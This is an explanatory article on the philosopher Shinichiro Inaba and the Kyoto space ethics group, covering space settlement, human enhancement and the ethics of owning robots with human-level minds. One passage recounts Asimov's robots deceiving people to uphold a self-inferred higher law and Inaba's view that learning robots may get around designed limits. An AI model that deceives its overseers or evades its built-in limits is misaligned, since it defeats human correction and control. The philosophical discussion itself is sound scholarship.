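# Shinichiro Inaba and the Kyoto University Space Ethics Group: Robots, AI and Human Expansion into Space

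## How the Kyoto space ethics group began and what Inaba did in it

Shinichiro Inaba (稲葉振一郎) is a Japanese social philosopher who writes on social ethics, work and science fiction. KAKEN's *稲葉 振一郎*, his entry in Japan's public database of research grants, lists him as a professor in the Faculty of Sociology at Meiji Gakuin University in Tokyo. By 2015 he was also affiliated with CAPE, the centre for applied philosophy and ethics in Kyoto University's Graduate School of Letters, and belonged to the small group of scholars building space ethics as a field in Japan. He had written two books on Japanese science fiction comics before he began working in space ethics, and in Inaba (2023), *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, he still describes science fiction as a likely intellectual resource for the field.

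Space ethics (宇宙倫理学) is the branch of applied ethics that studies the moral questions raised by human activity in space. Related branches include bioethics, environmental ethics and information ethics. In *宇宙倫理学とは* ("What Is Space Ethics?"), the Kyoto philosopher Tetsuji Iseda (2022) describes the field as the study of why people go to space, what they may do there, and whether an ethics developed under Earth's air and gravity would still hold on another world.

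The fullest account of how Japanese philosophers took up these questions is *宇宙倫理学の現状と展望* ("Space Ethics: Present State and Prospects"), by Makoto Kureha, Iseda, Inaba and six others who were involved. It appeared in late 2015 in a volume from the Japanese space agency, JAXA, and describes the field and their plans for it. The ethicist Masahiko Mizutani, who wrote the opening section, admits that the name "space ethics" first struck him as some kind of joke, and that audiences usually laughed when he used it.

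Mizutani begins his case for space ethics with the origins of applied ethics. In the later twentieth century, technologies such as organ transplants developed faster than law and custom, leaving what he calls a "policy vacuum". Space technology does not fit this account well, since most people encounter space only in the news or in films. He therefore puts more weight on a different reason, which is that unfamiliar problems force ethicists to revise their theories. Environmental ethicists have worked with one planet in mind, and would now have to consider orbital debris, the sharing of orbits and radio frequencies, and places that nobody owns. Bioethicists would have to ask what humans owe to alien organisms, or to children who grow up in a space colony and can no longer live normally on Earth. Mizutani hoped that such questions would reunite branches of applied ethics whose researchers had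 stopped talking to one another. He also gave the field the first task of answering critics who say that the money for crewed spaceflight should go to ending absolute poverty.

### From the Space Unit to the study group

Kyoto University founded its Unit of Synergetic Studies for Space, or Space Unit, in 2008. Most of its members were scientists and engineers, but it looked for partners in the humanities from the start. The university signed a cooperation agreement with JAXA the same year. From fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2013, the Unit and JAXA's space science institute ran a joint project on space as an environment for human life. JAXA also had a coordinator for the humanities and social sciences from 2010. Kureha and colleagues say the partnership with JAXA contributed a great deal to the start of space ethics at Kyoto.

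Outside speakers first brought ethics to the Unit. In March 2011, Masaki Nakamura of Osaka University spoke at its annual symposium about *The Ethics of Space Policy*, a UNESCO report from 2000. Later that year, JAXA and the Unit held a panel in Okinawa with Jacques Arnould, who works on ethical questions at the French space agency CNES.

Hiroaki Isobe, an astrophysicist who studied explosions on the Sun, wanted something more permanent. He looked after the Unit's links with the humanities, and he recruited Mizutani and Iseda from elsewhere in the university. He gave his reasons in the slides of a talk to applied philosophers, Isobe (2013), *宇宙と人文・社会科学、そして倫理学への期待* ("Space, the Humanities and Social Sciences, and What I Hope for from Ethics"). Space was changing from an object of pure science into a place where humans live and work. Biologists had spent years examining the ethical, legal and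 social issues of their research, but almost nobody outside space law had done the same for space.

Mizutani and Iseda gave their first joint talk, "First Steps in Space Ethics", at the Unit's symposium of 2 and 3 February 2013. Mizutani later recalled jokingly boasting that the two of them ranked among the world's top five researchers in the field, since so few people worked in it. Interest then spread through the Japan Association for Contemporary and Applied Philosophy, which made space ethics the topic of the main symposium at its annual meeting that April. In September 2014 about thirty people, most of them members of the association, spent three days with JAXA researchers discussing debris, uncrewed aircraft and the ethics of being an astronaut.

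Inaba first appears in this chronology on 10 January 2015, when he spoke at that year's Space Unit symposium on the ethics of space colonisation, meaning permanent human homes beyond Earth. He approached the subject through robots and posthumans, meaning descendants or successors of present humans whose bodies or minds differ greatly from ours. The year before, he had written about where space ethics meets the ethics of robots and of human enhancement (the use of technology to change human bodies or minds) in *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点*. In May 2015 he lectured on the subject at Kochi University of Technology. His slides, Inaba (2015), *宇宙倫理学の試み* ("An Attempt at Space Ethics"), open with the remark that the talk will begin with robot ethics.

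### The study group and its programme

The Space Unit and CAPE set up the Space Ethics Study Group (宇宙倫理学研究会) to carry on this work regularly. It first met on 5 July 2015, for a public reading of *Nobody Owns the Moon*, the British philosopher Tony Milligan's book on the ethics of space exploitation. On 31 August it discussed the UNESCO report and a 2014 special issue of the journal *Space Policy*. At both meetings, members reported on the texts and then everyone present debated them.

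Much of the argument was about what terms mean. International law does not define where space begins. "The survival of humanity" can describe several quite different outcomes, and writers who appeal to it seldom say which they mean. Property was a harder problem, because ownership is currently a right that a particular state guarantees, and it is unclear what owning something would mean in a place that belongs to no state.

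One exchange at the July meeting shows how far apart the disciplines were. A natural scientist asked why the philosophers did not treat the survival of humanity as everyone's highest duty, when the public and the space community often take that for granted. The philosophers replied that many of them doubt there is any single highest duty. They added that if survival came first, individuals might have a duty to bear children, and states might have a duty to make them do so.

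By November 2015 the group had thirteen members. Iseda was its head, and Nobutsugu Kanzaki, an environmental ethicist at Shiga University, was his deputy. Only five members were based mainly at Kyoto. The rest came from universities around the country and included philosophers and a specialist in international security. Inaba and Kanzaki both held CAPE affiliations alongside their posts elsewhere, but Inaba held no official position in the group.

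Kureha, a researcher at the Space Unit, did much of the writing. He is the first-named author of the 2015 report, wrote its description of the group and its discussions, and drafted the plan of work with Iseda. He and three other members also ran a science café at a university open day, where schoolchildren and adults used films and comics to debate whether people should fly into space. He later led the project behind Kyoto University's *将来の宇宙活動に伴う倫理的・法的・社会的影響と課題を解明* (2018), which announced a survey of the ethical, legal and social issues of space activity. Its seven authors included five other members of the 2015 group, but not Inaba.

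Applied ethicists in Japan had usually imported a field from abroad and then developed their own questions within it. Iseda and Kureha expected to do the same with space ethics but found little to import. The basic concepts were unclear, and nobody had mapped the problems or sorted the important ones from the rest. So they proposed to do this work themselves, and above all to look for questions that existing applied ethics could not answer.

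Their map divides "near" problems, which have already appeared, from "far" ones, which may arise later. The near list includes military satellites and other security uses of space, rocket accidents, public decisions about space technology, and businesses such as tourism. It omits debris, which plainly belongs there and which Mizutani elsewhere in the report calls the most immediate and urgent case. The far list includes changes in human beings as they settle in space, contact with alien life or intelligence, and the running of colonies, including control of their populations. The group planned to work on both kinds of problem at once. Mizutani had warned that it might not be easy to separate the speculative questions from the real ones.

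The results were to appear as a collection of research papers, the first of its kind in Japan. Showado published the volume as 宇宙倫理学 (*Space Ethics*) in 2018.

### Inaba's part of the 2015 report

The report names the author of each part. Inaba wrote section 3.3, a summary of his own research about three pages long, which comes between similar summaries by Isobe and Kanzaki. It outlines his arguments about who would settle space and about robots with human-level minds. Other members wrote the history of the group, the survey of foreign literature and the plan of work. The near/far distinction is therefore credited to Iseda and Kureha, though nearly everything Inaba discusses falls on the far side of it.

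That set him somewhat apart. The basic issues Kanzaki listed in a lecture on the field two years later did not include robots or posthumans. According to the Japan Science Society's *科学と倫理* (2017) ("Science and Ethics"), he listed the value of space development, the justification of its cost, the professional ethics of astronauts and the military use of civilian technology.

Mizutani's section nonetheless credits Inaba's 2014 paper with pioneering thoughts on enhancement and on people born away from Earth. Isobe had described the changes that space may bring to bodies and societies as a "grotesque hope" for humanity. He saw hope in them because they might restore a diversity that globalisation wears away, but found them grotesque because adapting to space would probably take genetic engineering or cyborg technology of a kind most societies now reject. He notes that this concern connects with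 Inaba's approach.

A record like this is good evidence for dates, offices, authorship and intentions, but much weaker evidence for influence. The account of the two meetings lists the points raised but not who raised them, so it does not show whether Inaba spoke, let alone whether he changed anyone's mind or his own. The agreement between him and Isobe could mean that one persuaded the other, or only that the same questions had occurred to both. The participants were also writing about their own project in a JAXA publication, and had some reason to make it look coherent. Inaba cannot have got the idea of linking space settlement to robots and enhancement from the study group's meetings, because he had published it before the group first met.

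He kept working with the group after this first phase. According to KAKEN, he took part in two later research projects, one under Kanzaki from 2016 to 2018 on the foundations of space ethics and one under Kureha from 2018 to 2022 on the social impact of space science and technology. Eleven of the twelve other people on the 2015 membership list appear among his co-researchers. KAKEN also lists his 2016 introduction to space ethics under Kanzaki's project, so the book is partly a product of the network, however much or little its members contributed to the argument.

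### The teaching programme

In fiscal 2021 Kyoto University began building a course in space ethics with education ministry funding, and in 2022 it admitted the first thirteen students. The programme's report for that year, *倫理学を基盤とした宇宙人材育成プログラムの開発と実践* (2023) ("Developing and Running an Ethics-Based Training Programme for Space"), presents the study group and its book as the groundwork for the course. The introductory lectures were modelled on the 2018 volume. Undergraduates, graduate students and members of the public could all enrol. They attended lectures, read academic texts together and did their own research project.

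The following year's report, Kyoto University's *倫理学を基盤とした宇宙人材育成プログラムの開発と実践* (2024), shows the range of topics the programme covered. The introductory lectures covered accidents, tourism, mining, security and debris, then enhancement, terraforming (remaking another planet so that humans can live there) and the supposed duty to keep humanity in existence. None of the lectures dealt with robots. The reading class read *Dark Skies*, Daniel Deudney's sceptical book on space expansion, and several students thought he had distorted the views of people who want to settle other worlds. One student, the head priest of a Kyoto temple, researched what to do with the dead in space. Another, whose essay the programme printed in full, asked whether parents may choose to have a child in space if the child will be worse off for it.

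Iseda had overall charge by 2023. Yuya Shimizu, a member of the study group since 2015, taught much of the course, and in November 2025 he and Iseda organised an international workshop on space ethics at CAPE. There is no evidence that Inaba taught on the programme. The staff tables for 2022 and 2023 do not list him, but they cover only people employed at Kyoto, so they do not rule out a guest lecture. He also did not speak in the ethics session of the Space Unit's *第15回宇宙ユニットシンポジウム「人類は宇宙に移住できるのか」* (2022) ("Can Humanity Migrate to Space?"), which was tied to the new programme. Iseda and his Kyoto colleague Satoshi Kodama gave the talks in that session.

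## Inaba's argument about who would settle space

Inaba had answered that symposium's question, whether humanity can migrate to space, eight years earlier in a 2014 paper that grew out of two talks to a Kyoto bioethics circle in late 2013. He argues that people with bodies like ours have little reason to settle far from Earth, and that the descendants of those who did might stop resembling us. He chose the topic because it lies between the practical problems of satellites and debris, which lawyers already handle, and contact with alien minds, which may never happen.

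### Science fiction as a starting point

Inaba first explains why nobody can forecast the distant future scientifically. To predict a system's behaviour, a scientist typically lists its variables, writes equations for how they change, and solves them from a known starting point. In living things and societies, however, new factors appear midway, or factors that were too small to matter become important. A modeller can allow for this only by including a hidden variable that controls when new factors appear. Inaba compares this to fixing a match, because the modeller would need knowledge that nobody has until afterwards.

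Inaba therefore gives up calculating the path history will take. He asks only which factors could matter, and so roughly where the path might go, and he calls this range the "space of possibilities". A novelist picks one interesting point in that space and describes it vividly. A good novel gives its readers a sense of the possibilities around that point, which researchers can map with their own methods. Inaba thinks it is mostly futile to read a novel as a forecast.

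Inaba also drew a hypothesis from recent fiction. Writers who took current physics seriously had largely stopped writing about people like us travelling to the stars. The explorers in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) are conscious programs. They travel as a thousand copies of their software city and wake only when a ship finds something interesting. Inaba took such books as a sign that writers had recognised how poorly suited human beings are to space, and he set out to check the idea against science and applied ethics. The idea needed checking because novelists are also influenced by fashion. Inaba himself traces an earlier wave of stories about telepathic supermen partly to a craze for spiritualism.

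### The premises

Inaba states his main assumptions only near the end of the paper. He assumes a liberal order, meaning a society with equal basic rights, the rule of law and a market economy. He does so partly on moral grounds, because he considers only futures he could accept, and partly because he expects civilisation to stay broadly liberal however far its technology advances.

In such a society people go to space by choice. Inaba sets aside cases in which an actual or imminent disaster drives them off the Earth, but still considers people who foresee a risk of disaster and decide to settle space as insurance.

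### Why most people would stay

In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building huge free-floating colonies near Earth, with an Earth-like environment inside, because he expected the population to outgrow the planet. Inaba thinks this reason largely no longer applies. Population growth has slowed sharply, and he expects the population to level off in this century or the next unless lifespans lengthen dramatically. He also expects better mining and more efficient use to keep resources from running out soon, though he relies for this on Bjørn Lomborg's *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a much-disputed book.

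New wealth from asteroids, such as metals, water and hydrocarbons, might still draw people into space. For most of history, newly opened land led to larger populations. But once societies pass through the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones, they tend to spend new wealth on higher living standards and education. Inaba expects them to do the same with wealth from space.

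That leaves people who want to live apart from everyone else. They would have to pay for the colony and give up almost every convenience of a connected world. Inaba links them to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a framework for utopias, in which each group founds the community it wants. How far human settlement spreads would depend mainly on how many such people there are.

He was even more pessimistic in his May 2015 lecture. He told the students that no resource in space is worth the cost of bringing it back to Earth, and that crewed flight may end up as an "impractical luxury". This is in some tension with the 2014 paper, in which mining colonies make sense only if asteroid resources are worth more than it costs to reach them. Miners could sell to customers in space instead, but those customers would first need a reason to be there.

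### Hollow asteroids and slow conversations

Lifting goods out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy, so a distant colony would have to make almost everything it used. A free-floating colony could grow food in sunlight but would have no metals of its own. Inaba thinks settlers would do better to hollow out part of an asteroid, live inside and mine the rest. The rock would also shield them from cosmic radiation. In his part of the 2015 report by Kureha and colleagues, he gives radiation and the cost of lifting materials as the main reasons against O'Neill's free-floating design. Colonies on planets or large moons would have to lift any exports out of their own gravity.

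Asteroid colonies would still need to trade, because some asteroids are rich in metal and others in water or hydrocarbons. Inaba guesses that a colony's mine would run out after a few decades to a few centuries, and the residents would then have to find another export or move to another asteroid.

Settlers could tow their asteroid to the neighbourhood of the Moon, at enormous expense, or leave it in its original orbit. Leaving it there costs nothing, but it puts them too far away for live conversation. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay is simply the distance divided by that speed:

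| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Middle of the asteroid belt, at its nearest | 255 million km | 14 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Middle of the asteroid belt, at its farthest | 555 million km | 31 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | about 4 light years | about 4 years | about 8 years |

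People near the Moon could talk to Earth with slightly awkward pauses. In 2014 Inaba called operating machines remotely at that distance all but impossible, but in 2015 he called it possible to some degree. For settlers in the belt, he says, communication would go back to the age of letters.

He sees this as a reversal of history. Early humans spread over the Earth on foot and lost touch with one another. Since the rise of cities and writing, the main trend has been for scattered groups to come back together, often by conquest. Colonies in the asteroid belt would scatter people again.

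The delay may matter less than Inaba suggests. European colonists waited months for letters and still shared a language, a religion and much of their law with the countries they had left. Settlers in the belt could receive every new book and film from Earth within an hour. The time and expense of travelling in person would probably isolate them more than the delay would.

### Three possible futures

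Inaba describes three ways in which things could turn out:

- **Few workers.** Nearly everyone stays on Earth. Many more people work in space, and some live there almost permanently, but they keep their earthly nationalities and never form a community large enough to claim independence.
- **Colonies near Earth.** Some mining bases around the Moon's orbit grow into towns of ten thousand people or more. They gain some self-government and might become new states, which would give international lawyers a hard problem. Their people remain part of Earth's civilisation, because they can still talk to it.
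- **Distant independent colonies.** Large settlements survive far from Earth and largely support themselves. Nobody need have planned them, since a big mining base could become a colony once its workers stayed for years and had children.

Inaba worries only about the distant colonies, whose people could diverge from those on Earth over hundreds or thousands of years, first in culture and institutions and eventually in body and mind. He does not think this is certain, because people who live in an artificial environment might guard its Earth-like conditions more strictly than any city on Earth does. But if they could not reproduce Earth's air, water and microbes closely enough, they might have to alter themselves. As an extreme case, Inaba cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's vision of humans engineered to live in a vacuum, among plants that grow in open space. These humans and the people of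 Earth could meet only if one side wore spacesuits.

Settlers could prevent the split by maintaining a close copy of Earth's environment, but Inaba doubts that anyone would find this worth the cost. He provisionally concludes that if humanity wants to stay roughly as it is biologically, it should limit itself to research and mining in space rather than settle there permanently. This conclusion does not hold if people do not mind changing.

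Altering people would not necessarily make settlement cheap either, because someone with a body suited to deep space may fit badly into society at home. The cost would fall if many people had already altered themselves for other reasons, even as a hobby. Inaba insists that a liberal society could not set out to bring this about for the sake of space travel. By 2015, his tentative answer to who would settle space was a society in which some people have already altered themselves or in which robots act on their own will.

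Travel to other stars makes the problem worse. At three per cent of the speed of light, a ship would need more than three centuries to reach a star ten light years away. The ship would have to be a colony in its own right, and its people could not turn back or call for help. In *Nobody Owns the Moon*, Milligan also raises the moral objection that those who are born and die on the way never chose the voyage and never see where it leads. Inaba concludes that such journeys would need people with vastly longer lives, or robots in place of people.

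### Does humanity have a duty to spread?

Some philosophers think humanity ought to expand into space whether or not many people want to go. Gonzalo Munévar defended this view in the 2014 special issue of *Space Policy* that the study group discussed the following year. He argued against critics who see no value in the survival of humanity as such, and against those who would protect humanity by controlling population and looking after the Earth. Kureha and colleagues point out in their summary that he does not say which kinds of space activity his argument would justify.

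In 2011, James Schwartz gave three grounds for a duty to support space exploration: it can provide resources, it can help protect the Earth from asteroid impacts, and people will eventually have to leave because the Sun will burn out. Inaba's limit of research and mining allows for the first two. The third requires settlement, but the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so this ground gives little reason to start settling space now.

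Schwartz has also argued that science should come first where it conflicts with mining or colonisation. Members of the study group doubted that the two could conflict in every case, since space development depends on science. More recently, Planetary Radio (2025) presented Schwartz's case that science is itself a moral obligation. Inaba disputes little of this.

A duty to spread could even weaken efforts to protect the Earth. *The moral duty to explore space 2* (2018), a philosopher's blog post on Schwartz's argument, describes the worry that people who know of ample resources elsewhere will use up the Earth's more quickly. Kanzaki raised a similar concern in the 2015 report, that publicity for plans such as Mars One, a scheme for one-way trips to Mars, might persuade people that human survival no longer depends on keeping the Earth habitable.

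The duty may also be real but not decisive. Milligan (2011), in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life*, calls it important but not overriding, because it can conflict with other duties, such as the pursuit of justice. The study group's philosophers went further and doubted that any single duty comes first. They warned that a supreme duty of survival might oblige some people to have children. It might also oblige some to emigrate, which Inaba's liberal premises rule out. A weaker duty would avoid this objection, because a government could pay for colonies and let volunteers settle them.

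Inaba's exemption for voluntary insurance allows that, but it creates a difficulty for his argument. A colony that depends on supplies from Earth is poor insurance, because it would not outlast the Earth for long. The best insurance would be a large, distant and self-sufficient settlement, which is where he expects people to change most. Anyone who settles space to save humanity must therefore decide what counts as saving it. Mizutani had asked in the 2015 report whether "the survival of humanity" means the survival of human individuals or of human DNA. Inaba's argument is no objection to the duty if altered descendants count as humanity, but if they do not, the safest colony might not save humanity.

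In his 2023 article on Asimov, Inaba discusses a reason to spread into space that does not depend on disaster. He notes that total utilitarians, who judge a world by the sum of happiness in it, have reason to want more people and therefore more room. He adds that a larger population, spread over varied environments, might produce more culture and discovery and so raise average happiness too. But his 2014 argument gives no reason to expect that people with more room would have more children. In the 2023 article, too, he wants the costs and risks weighed before large-scale settlement begins.

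### The 2016 book and Ohba's review

Inaba developed the argument at book length in 宇宙倫理学入門 ("Introduction to Space Ethics: Does Artificial Intelligence Dream of Space Colonies?"), which Nakanishiya published in 2016. Throughout the book, he asks what kind of expansion into space, especially what kind of colonisation, a liberal ethics could permit. He sets out his liberal standpoint in the first chapter, then discusses space colonies, the point of settling space, travel between stars and robots with the standing of persons. In the last two chapters, he returns to the present with a survey of space fiction and a second look at liberalism.

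Hirotsugu Ohba (2018) reviewed the book in the journal 社会と倫理 ("Society and Ethics"). He was listed as a member of the study group in 2015, so he was reviewing a colleague's work. He calls the book timely and ambitious, and admires how Inaba extends applied ethics into the far future and connects space with artificial intelligence, two subjects scholars had usually treated separately. He also thinks the title is wrong, because an introduction should have covered more familiar topics and this book is really an ethics of space colonisation.

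His main criticisms concern liberalism. He argues that liberal states are never purely liberal, and that nationalism and similar forces drove them into space while liberalism tended to hold them back. He therefore thinks Inaba should have examined nationalism as well. This criticism weakens Inaba's prediction more than his ethics. Inaba can still ask what a liberal society ought to permit, but if governments send people to space for prestige or power, his account of who would go leaves out an important motive.

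Ohba also points out that liberalism restrains governments but encourages private ventures. A few early arrivals could set rules in space that favor themselves over those who came later, and might even threaten the people who stayed on Earth. This exposes a gap in Inaba's 2014 conclusion, in which he advises humanity as a whole to stop at research and mining, because on his own premises nobody decides for everyone. A small group that did not mind its descendants changing could found a distant colony anyway, and a liberal state would struggle to justify stopping it.

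Finally, Ohba wonders whether liberalism will eventually cease to be suitable. On a spacecraft, one person can kill everyone by making a hole in the hull, so residents may not be able to have the freedoms that people have on Earth. He grants that sturdier craft might allow more freedom, though perhaps of a different kind. Inaba had already warned in 2014 that forced labour could reappear in remote settlements that nobody on Earth could easily monitor or help. Inaba regarded this as a failure to live up to liberal principles, whereas Ohba doubts that the principles themselves would suit life in space, particularly if morality is a product of evolution on Earth or if machines more capable than humans come to play the leading role.

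## Inaba's argument about robots with human-level minds

Inaba had ruled out ordinary human crews for journeys between stars, which left only robots or people with vastly longer lives. In the rest of his 2014 paper, he asks what kind of mind the robots would need, and whether anyone may make and own a machine with such a mind.

### Why a probe might need a mind

A probe without passengers can be small and light because it carries no food, no air and no fuel for the trip home. A launcher that stays behind could accelerate it to close to the speed of light. But signals would take years each way, so nobody on Earth could steer it, and radio would be useful only for sending back results.

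Engineers could plan much of the probe's mission in advance. Astronomers can learn which planets a star has from several light years away, and a stored program could take the probe into orbit around one of them, perhaps even land it. But Inaba thinks that moving across unknown ground and choosing what to examine would require judgement on the spot.

Meeting living things would be harder, and meeting intelligent ones hardest. A distant observer might detect a civilisation that uses radio but would miss one without industry, which a probe could find only by looking closely from orbit. The probe could then keep its distance, report home and wait years or decades for a decision, but it could not wait once it had landed and met someone. Inaba concludes that the best preparation would be a robot with an almost fully human intellect.

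Inaba admits that this need is narrow. Searches have already made it very unlikely that anyone within a few tens of light years uses radio, and simpler probes could still do valuable work on stars and planets. In the 2015 Kochi lecture he narrowed the need further, since a visit would make sense only after observers on Earth had found a promising candidate. Exploration therefore gives only a weak reason to build such robots, but the ethical argument does not depend on it. Inaba soon sets space aside to ask what a society would owe these machines, whatever their job.

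### Persons for sale

Inaba uses "natural person" for a biological human with the moral standing of a person, and "artificial person" for a manufactured being with the same standing. In the English of his 2023 article, he calls artificial persons the "artificial human beings" of science fiction. He says he knows of no reason in principle why engineers could not make one, but he does not try to prove that they could. By his practical test, a machine counts as having roughly human intelligence and freedom if people cannot help treating it as human.

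Many roboticists see no point in making a robot with a human-level mind. In the Kochi lecture, Inaba cites a book by the engineer Shigeo Hirose for the view that humans are the most efficient choice for work that humans can do. A robot for other work should have whatever body the work requires. Inaba himself also argues, drawing on research into social intelligence, that a mind like ours can develop only among other minds, so an artificial person would have to live in human society and look human enough to fit in. A human mind in a body built for mining or combat would be a "monster". He finds a solution in Naoki Urasawa's comic *PLUTO*, where fighting robots have a second, human-looking body for everyday life.

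The first few artificial persons would cause little trouble. Their developers would bring them up with care, and society would share the cost. The trouble would start with mass production. A customer who bought an artificial person would be buying a slave, and a maker who kept ownership would also be a slaveholder. A maker who freed each robot on completion would wrong nobody but could not recover the cost.

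The demand for explorers explains why somebody might want artificial persons, but it does not justify producing a person for a fixed purpose and forcing them to serve it. Inaba stresses that even a large budget would not justify this, because the robot has rights that others may not limit at all, or may limit only if they compensate the robot.

Inaba's solution is to treat the robot like a child. People have children out of love, or because they hope for support in old age or want someone to take over the family business. Parents may encourage a child to fulfil these hopes, but they may not compel it. Similarly, Inaba suggests, a buyer could hold a robot for a limited time if they agreed to free it later. Once the owner had recovered the investment, the robot would go free if it wanted freedom and could manage it. If both wished to continue the arrangement, they would sign an ordinary employment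 contract.

Inaba compares this with the position of freed slaves and indentured workers, and refers readers to *オタクの遺伝子*, his 2005 book on the comics artist Yuichi Hasegawa. So he was already thinking about limited-term ownership about ten years before the study group first met.

He also argues that owners could never fully control such robots. A robot that can take over complicated work must be able to judge for itself, and therefore to disobey. Designers could build in limits such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. But a robot that learns may find a way around its limits, much as humans, who cannot fly like birds, built aircraft. In Asimov's stories, robots eventually inferred a higher law about protecting humanity as a whole, and deceived people to uphold it. Inaba infers that a maker's liability for a robot must have limits, as a parent's does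 for a child.

The comparison with children fails on the question of repayment. Parents may not keep a grown child until the child has paid back the cost of its upbringing. A law that let them do so would create debt bondage, and Inaba uses the term "debt slave" for the robot's position. Many indentured workers signed a contract, but the robot would begin its life owing a debt it never agreed to. The owner would also have an incentive to exaggerate that debt. Public funding of the kind Inaba expects for the prototypes would remove the debt, but taxpayers would then need a reason to pay for new persons.

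Inaba predicts that the system would lead to abuse far worse than anything slaves, servants and children have suffered. He thinks the goodwill of natural persons would not be enough to keep the system stable, and that the robots would have to demand their rights.

### Building an explorer and altering one

An artificial person built for deep space could do most of what a natural person can, and could also live far longer and survive in places that would kill us. Inaba points out that making such a being raises almost the same moral problem as altering a human for the same job. In both cases, somebody gives a person unusual abilities to make that person useful for a particular project.

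An adult must at least give informed consent to being altered. Changing a person's genes before birth is much harder to justify, because nobody can ask that person for consent. A new robot likewise cannot agree to its own design, so consent can apply only to what it does afterwards.

Inaba thinks a robot's mind might move from one body to another, or run on a network and use bodies as remote tools, while a human mind cannot leave its brain. A robot might therefore take on a dangerous mission at far less risk to itself. He expects this to make robots much cheaper to recruit than altered humans, but they must still consent, and the budget must include whatever reward persuades them to go.

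In Kochi he applied this to missions with no return. Among billions of humans, a few would volunteer even for a suicidal voyage and could take responsibility for that choice, but their bodies are useless for travel between stars. A robot could have the right body, but one built only for that voyage would never have had another life to choose. Inaba notes the paradox that we would have to be more careful with robots than with humans. He explains that a robot would depend on its makers, which would put it in a position like that of a child, a slave, a pet or a farm animal.

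A designer might try to get around Inaba's requirement of consent by building a robot that longs to go. The robot would volunteer, and it might be happier on the voyage than anywhere else. The requirement does not clearly exclude this. Inaba's remark about having no other life to choose suggests that he would object, since the makers would have decided the robot's answer in advance. But he allows parents to shape what their children want, sometimes deliberately, so he would need to say how much shaping is too much.

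As with altered humans, volunteers would be easiest to find in a society where artificial persons were already common and lived in many different ways. Some might choose deep space for their own reasons, as a few humans choose to winter in Antarctica. Here too, Inaba holds that a space programme may benefit from such a society but rules out creating one for the sake of space travel, because in a liberal order people's own choices determine what kinds of people there are.

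### Robots as working animals

Inaba doubts that anyone would make artificial persons in large numbers. People can raise natural persons instead, and those who cannot have a child would usually adopt one rather than buy a robot. He expects manufacturers to keep most robots at about the level of a working animal or a pet. Such a robot could act for itself as a sheepdog does, but it could not sign a contract for its owner or answer for its actions in court.

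Inaba thinks sheepdog-like robots may pose a harder ethical problem than artificial persons, whom we would simply have to treat as people. Modern law divides the world into persons and things, and animals already fit badly into either group. Since such a robot cannot bear responsibility, he holds that it has no rights in the strict sense, though its owner must not mistreat it and should look after its welfare. An ethics for these robots would focus less on rights and duties than on care, training, and the character of the people who provide them. His link between rights and responsibility is open to question, because babies cannot be held responsible for what they do, yet few people would conclude that they have no rights.

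AI has not developed along this line. The systems of 2026 can do things no sheepdog can, such as write software, prove theorems and discuss philosophy, yet companies own them and sell their work like any other product. Either these companies are already doing something close to what Inaba calls slavery, or human-level ability in many tasks is not enough to make something a person.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch gives grounds for the second view in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He distinguishes intelligence from sentience, which he defines as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A very capable system might feel nothing, and a much simpler one, such as a working copy of a small animal's brain, might be sentient. Birch also warns that language models learn from human writing and can therefore reproduce the behaviour we normally take as a sign of feeling. This is a serious problem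 for Inaba's practical test, because if a machine imitates humans well, people may find it impossible not to treat it as human, whether or not it has any experiences.

Inaba could reply, as some philosophers would, that persons in his sense have rights because they judge, choose and take responsibility, whether or not they have feelings. But it is hard to say how a one-way voyage could harm a being for whom nothing ever goes well or badly. If engineers could build a probe with human-level judgement and no feelings, most of his objection to sending it would disappear. However, they would have to know that it had no feelings, and Birch's warning suggests that they could not tell this from its behaviour. Limiting robots to the intelligence of a sheepdog would not necessarily be safer, because a sheepdog can suffer.

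### Is there any work for artificial persons?

In his part of the 2015 report, Inaba put his doubts about demand in economic terms. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do to perform it, even if others do every task better. He suspected that artificial persons might have no such advantage anywhere, because ordinary people could do the work that needs a person and mindless machines could do the rest. Deep space looked like the best candidate for an exception because, as the Kochi lecture explains, the work there is too far away for remote control and may be too fast for a human brain, yet it needs judgement on the spot. He left the question open in the report and said he was still working on it.

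Inaba summarises the 2016 monograph's argument in a later paper, *「コンタクト・パラドックス」とその同類たち* ("The 'Contact Paradox' and Its Relatives"). Altered humans or artificial persons might well choose to settle space, even in a liberal society. But large-scale settlement would require many of them to exist already as ordinary members of society, not just a few specialists. That would require a demand for them, and Inaba could think of hardly any apart from large-scale settlement itself. He calls this a vicious circle. Artificial persons may be most useful in deep space, but that does not explain how they would come to exist.

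Part of his doubt was about cost. In the 2015 report he suggested that even a mass-produced artificial person might cost as much as raising and educating a human. This is plausible if each robot has to grow up among people, but today's AI models learned mostly from human writing instead. Training a leading model costs far more than raising a child, but the developer pays once and can then run as many copies as its computers will hold. The price of a given level of ability has also dropped rapidly. A mind no longer has to be expensive, though robot bodies still cost money and a probe to another star would cost a great deal.

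Cheap copies would shorten the period of ownership that Inaba proposed. For example, if training cost a billion dollars and the maker ran a million copies, each would owe a thousand dollars, which a skilled worker could pay off in days. The maker would then find it hard to justify owning a copy for years to recover its cost. On Inaba's premises, every copy would also be a separate person with its own claim to freedom, so a company could add a million people to the population in an afternoon.

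The vicious circle looks weaker too, because the demand for capable artificial minds came from offices and software firms, not from space projects. In the later paper Inaba allows that inventors often create things nobody asked for and find customers afterwards. But customers in 2026 are paying for mental work, and few of them would want a worker who could refuse the job or leave. If AI systems turned out to be persons and the law forbade owning them, much of that demand might vanish, and the circle would then return for artificial persons who were free.

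### What natural persons could still offer

Inaba ends the 2014 paper by supposing that artificial persons do find a place in the economy. He starts from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which rich people have themselves scanned before they die and live on as software "Copies". Even the richest Copies run at less than a tenth of human speed. They cannot compete for work, so they pay for their computing time from investments they made while alive.

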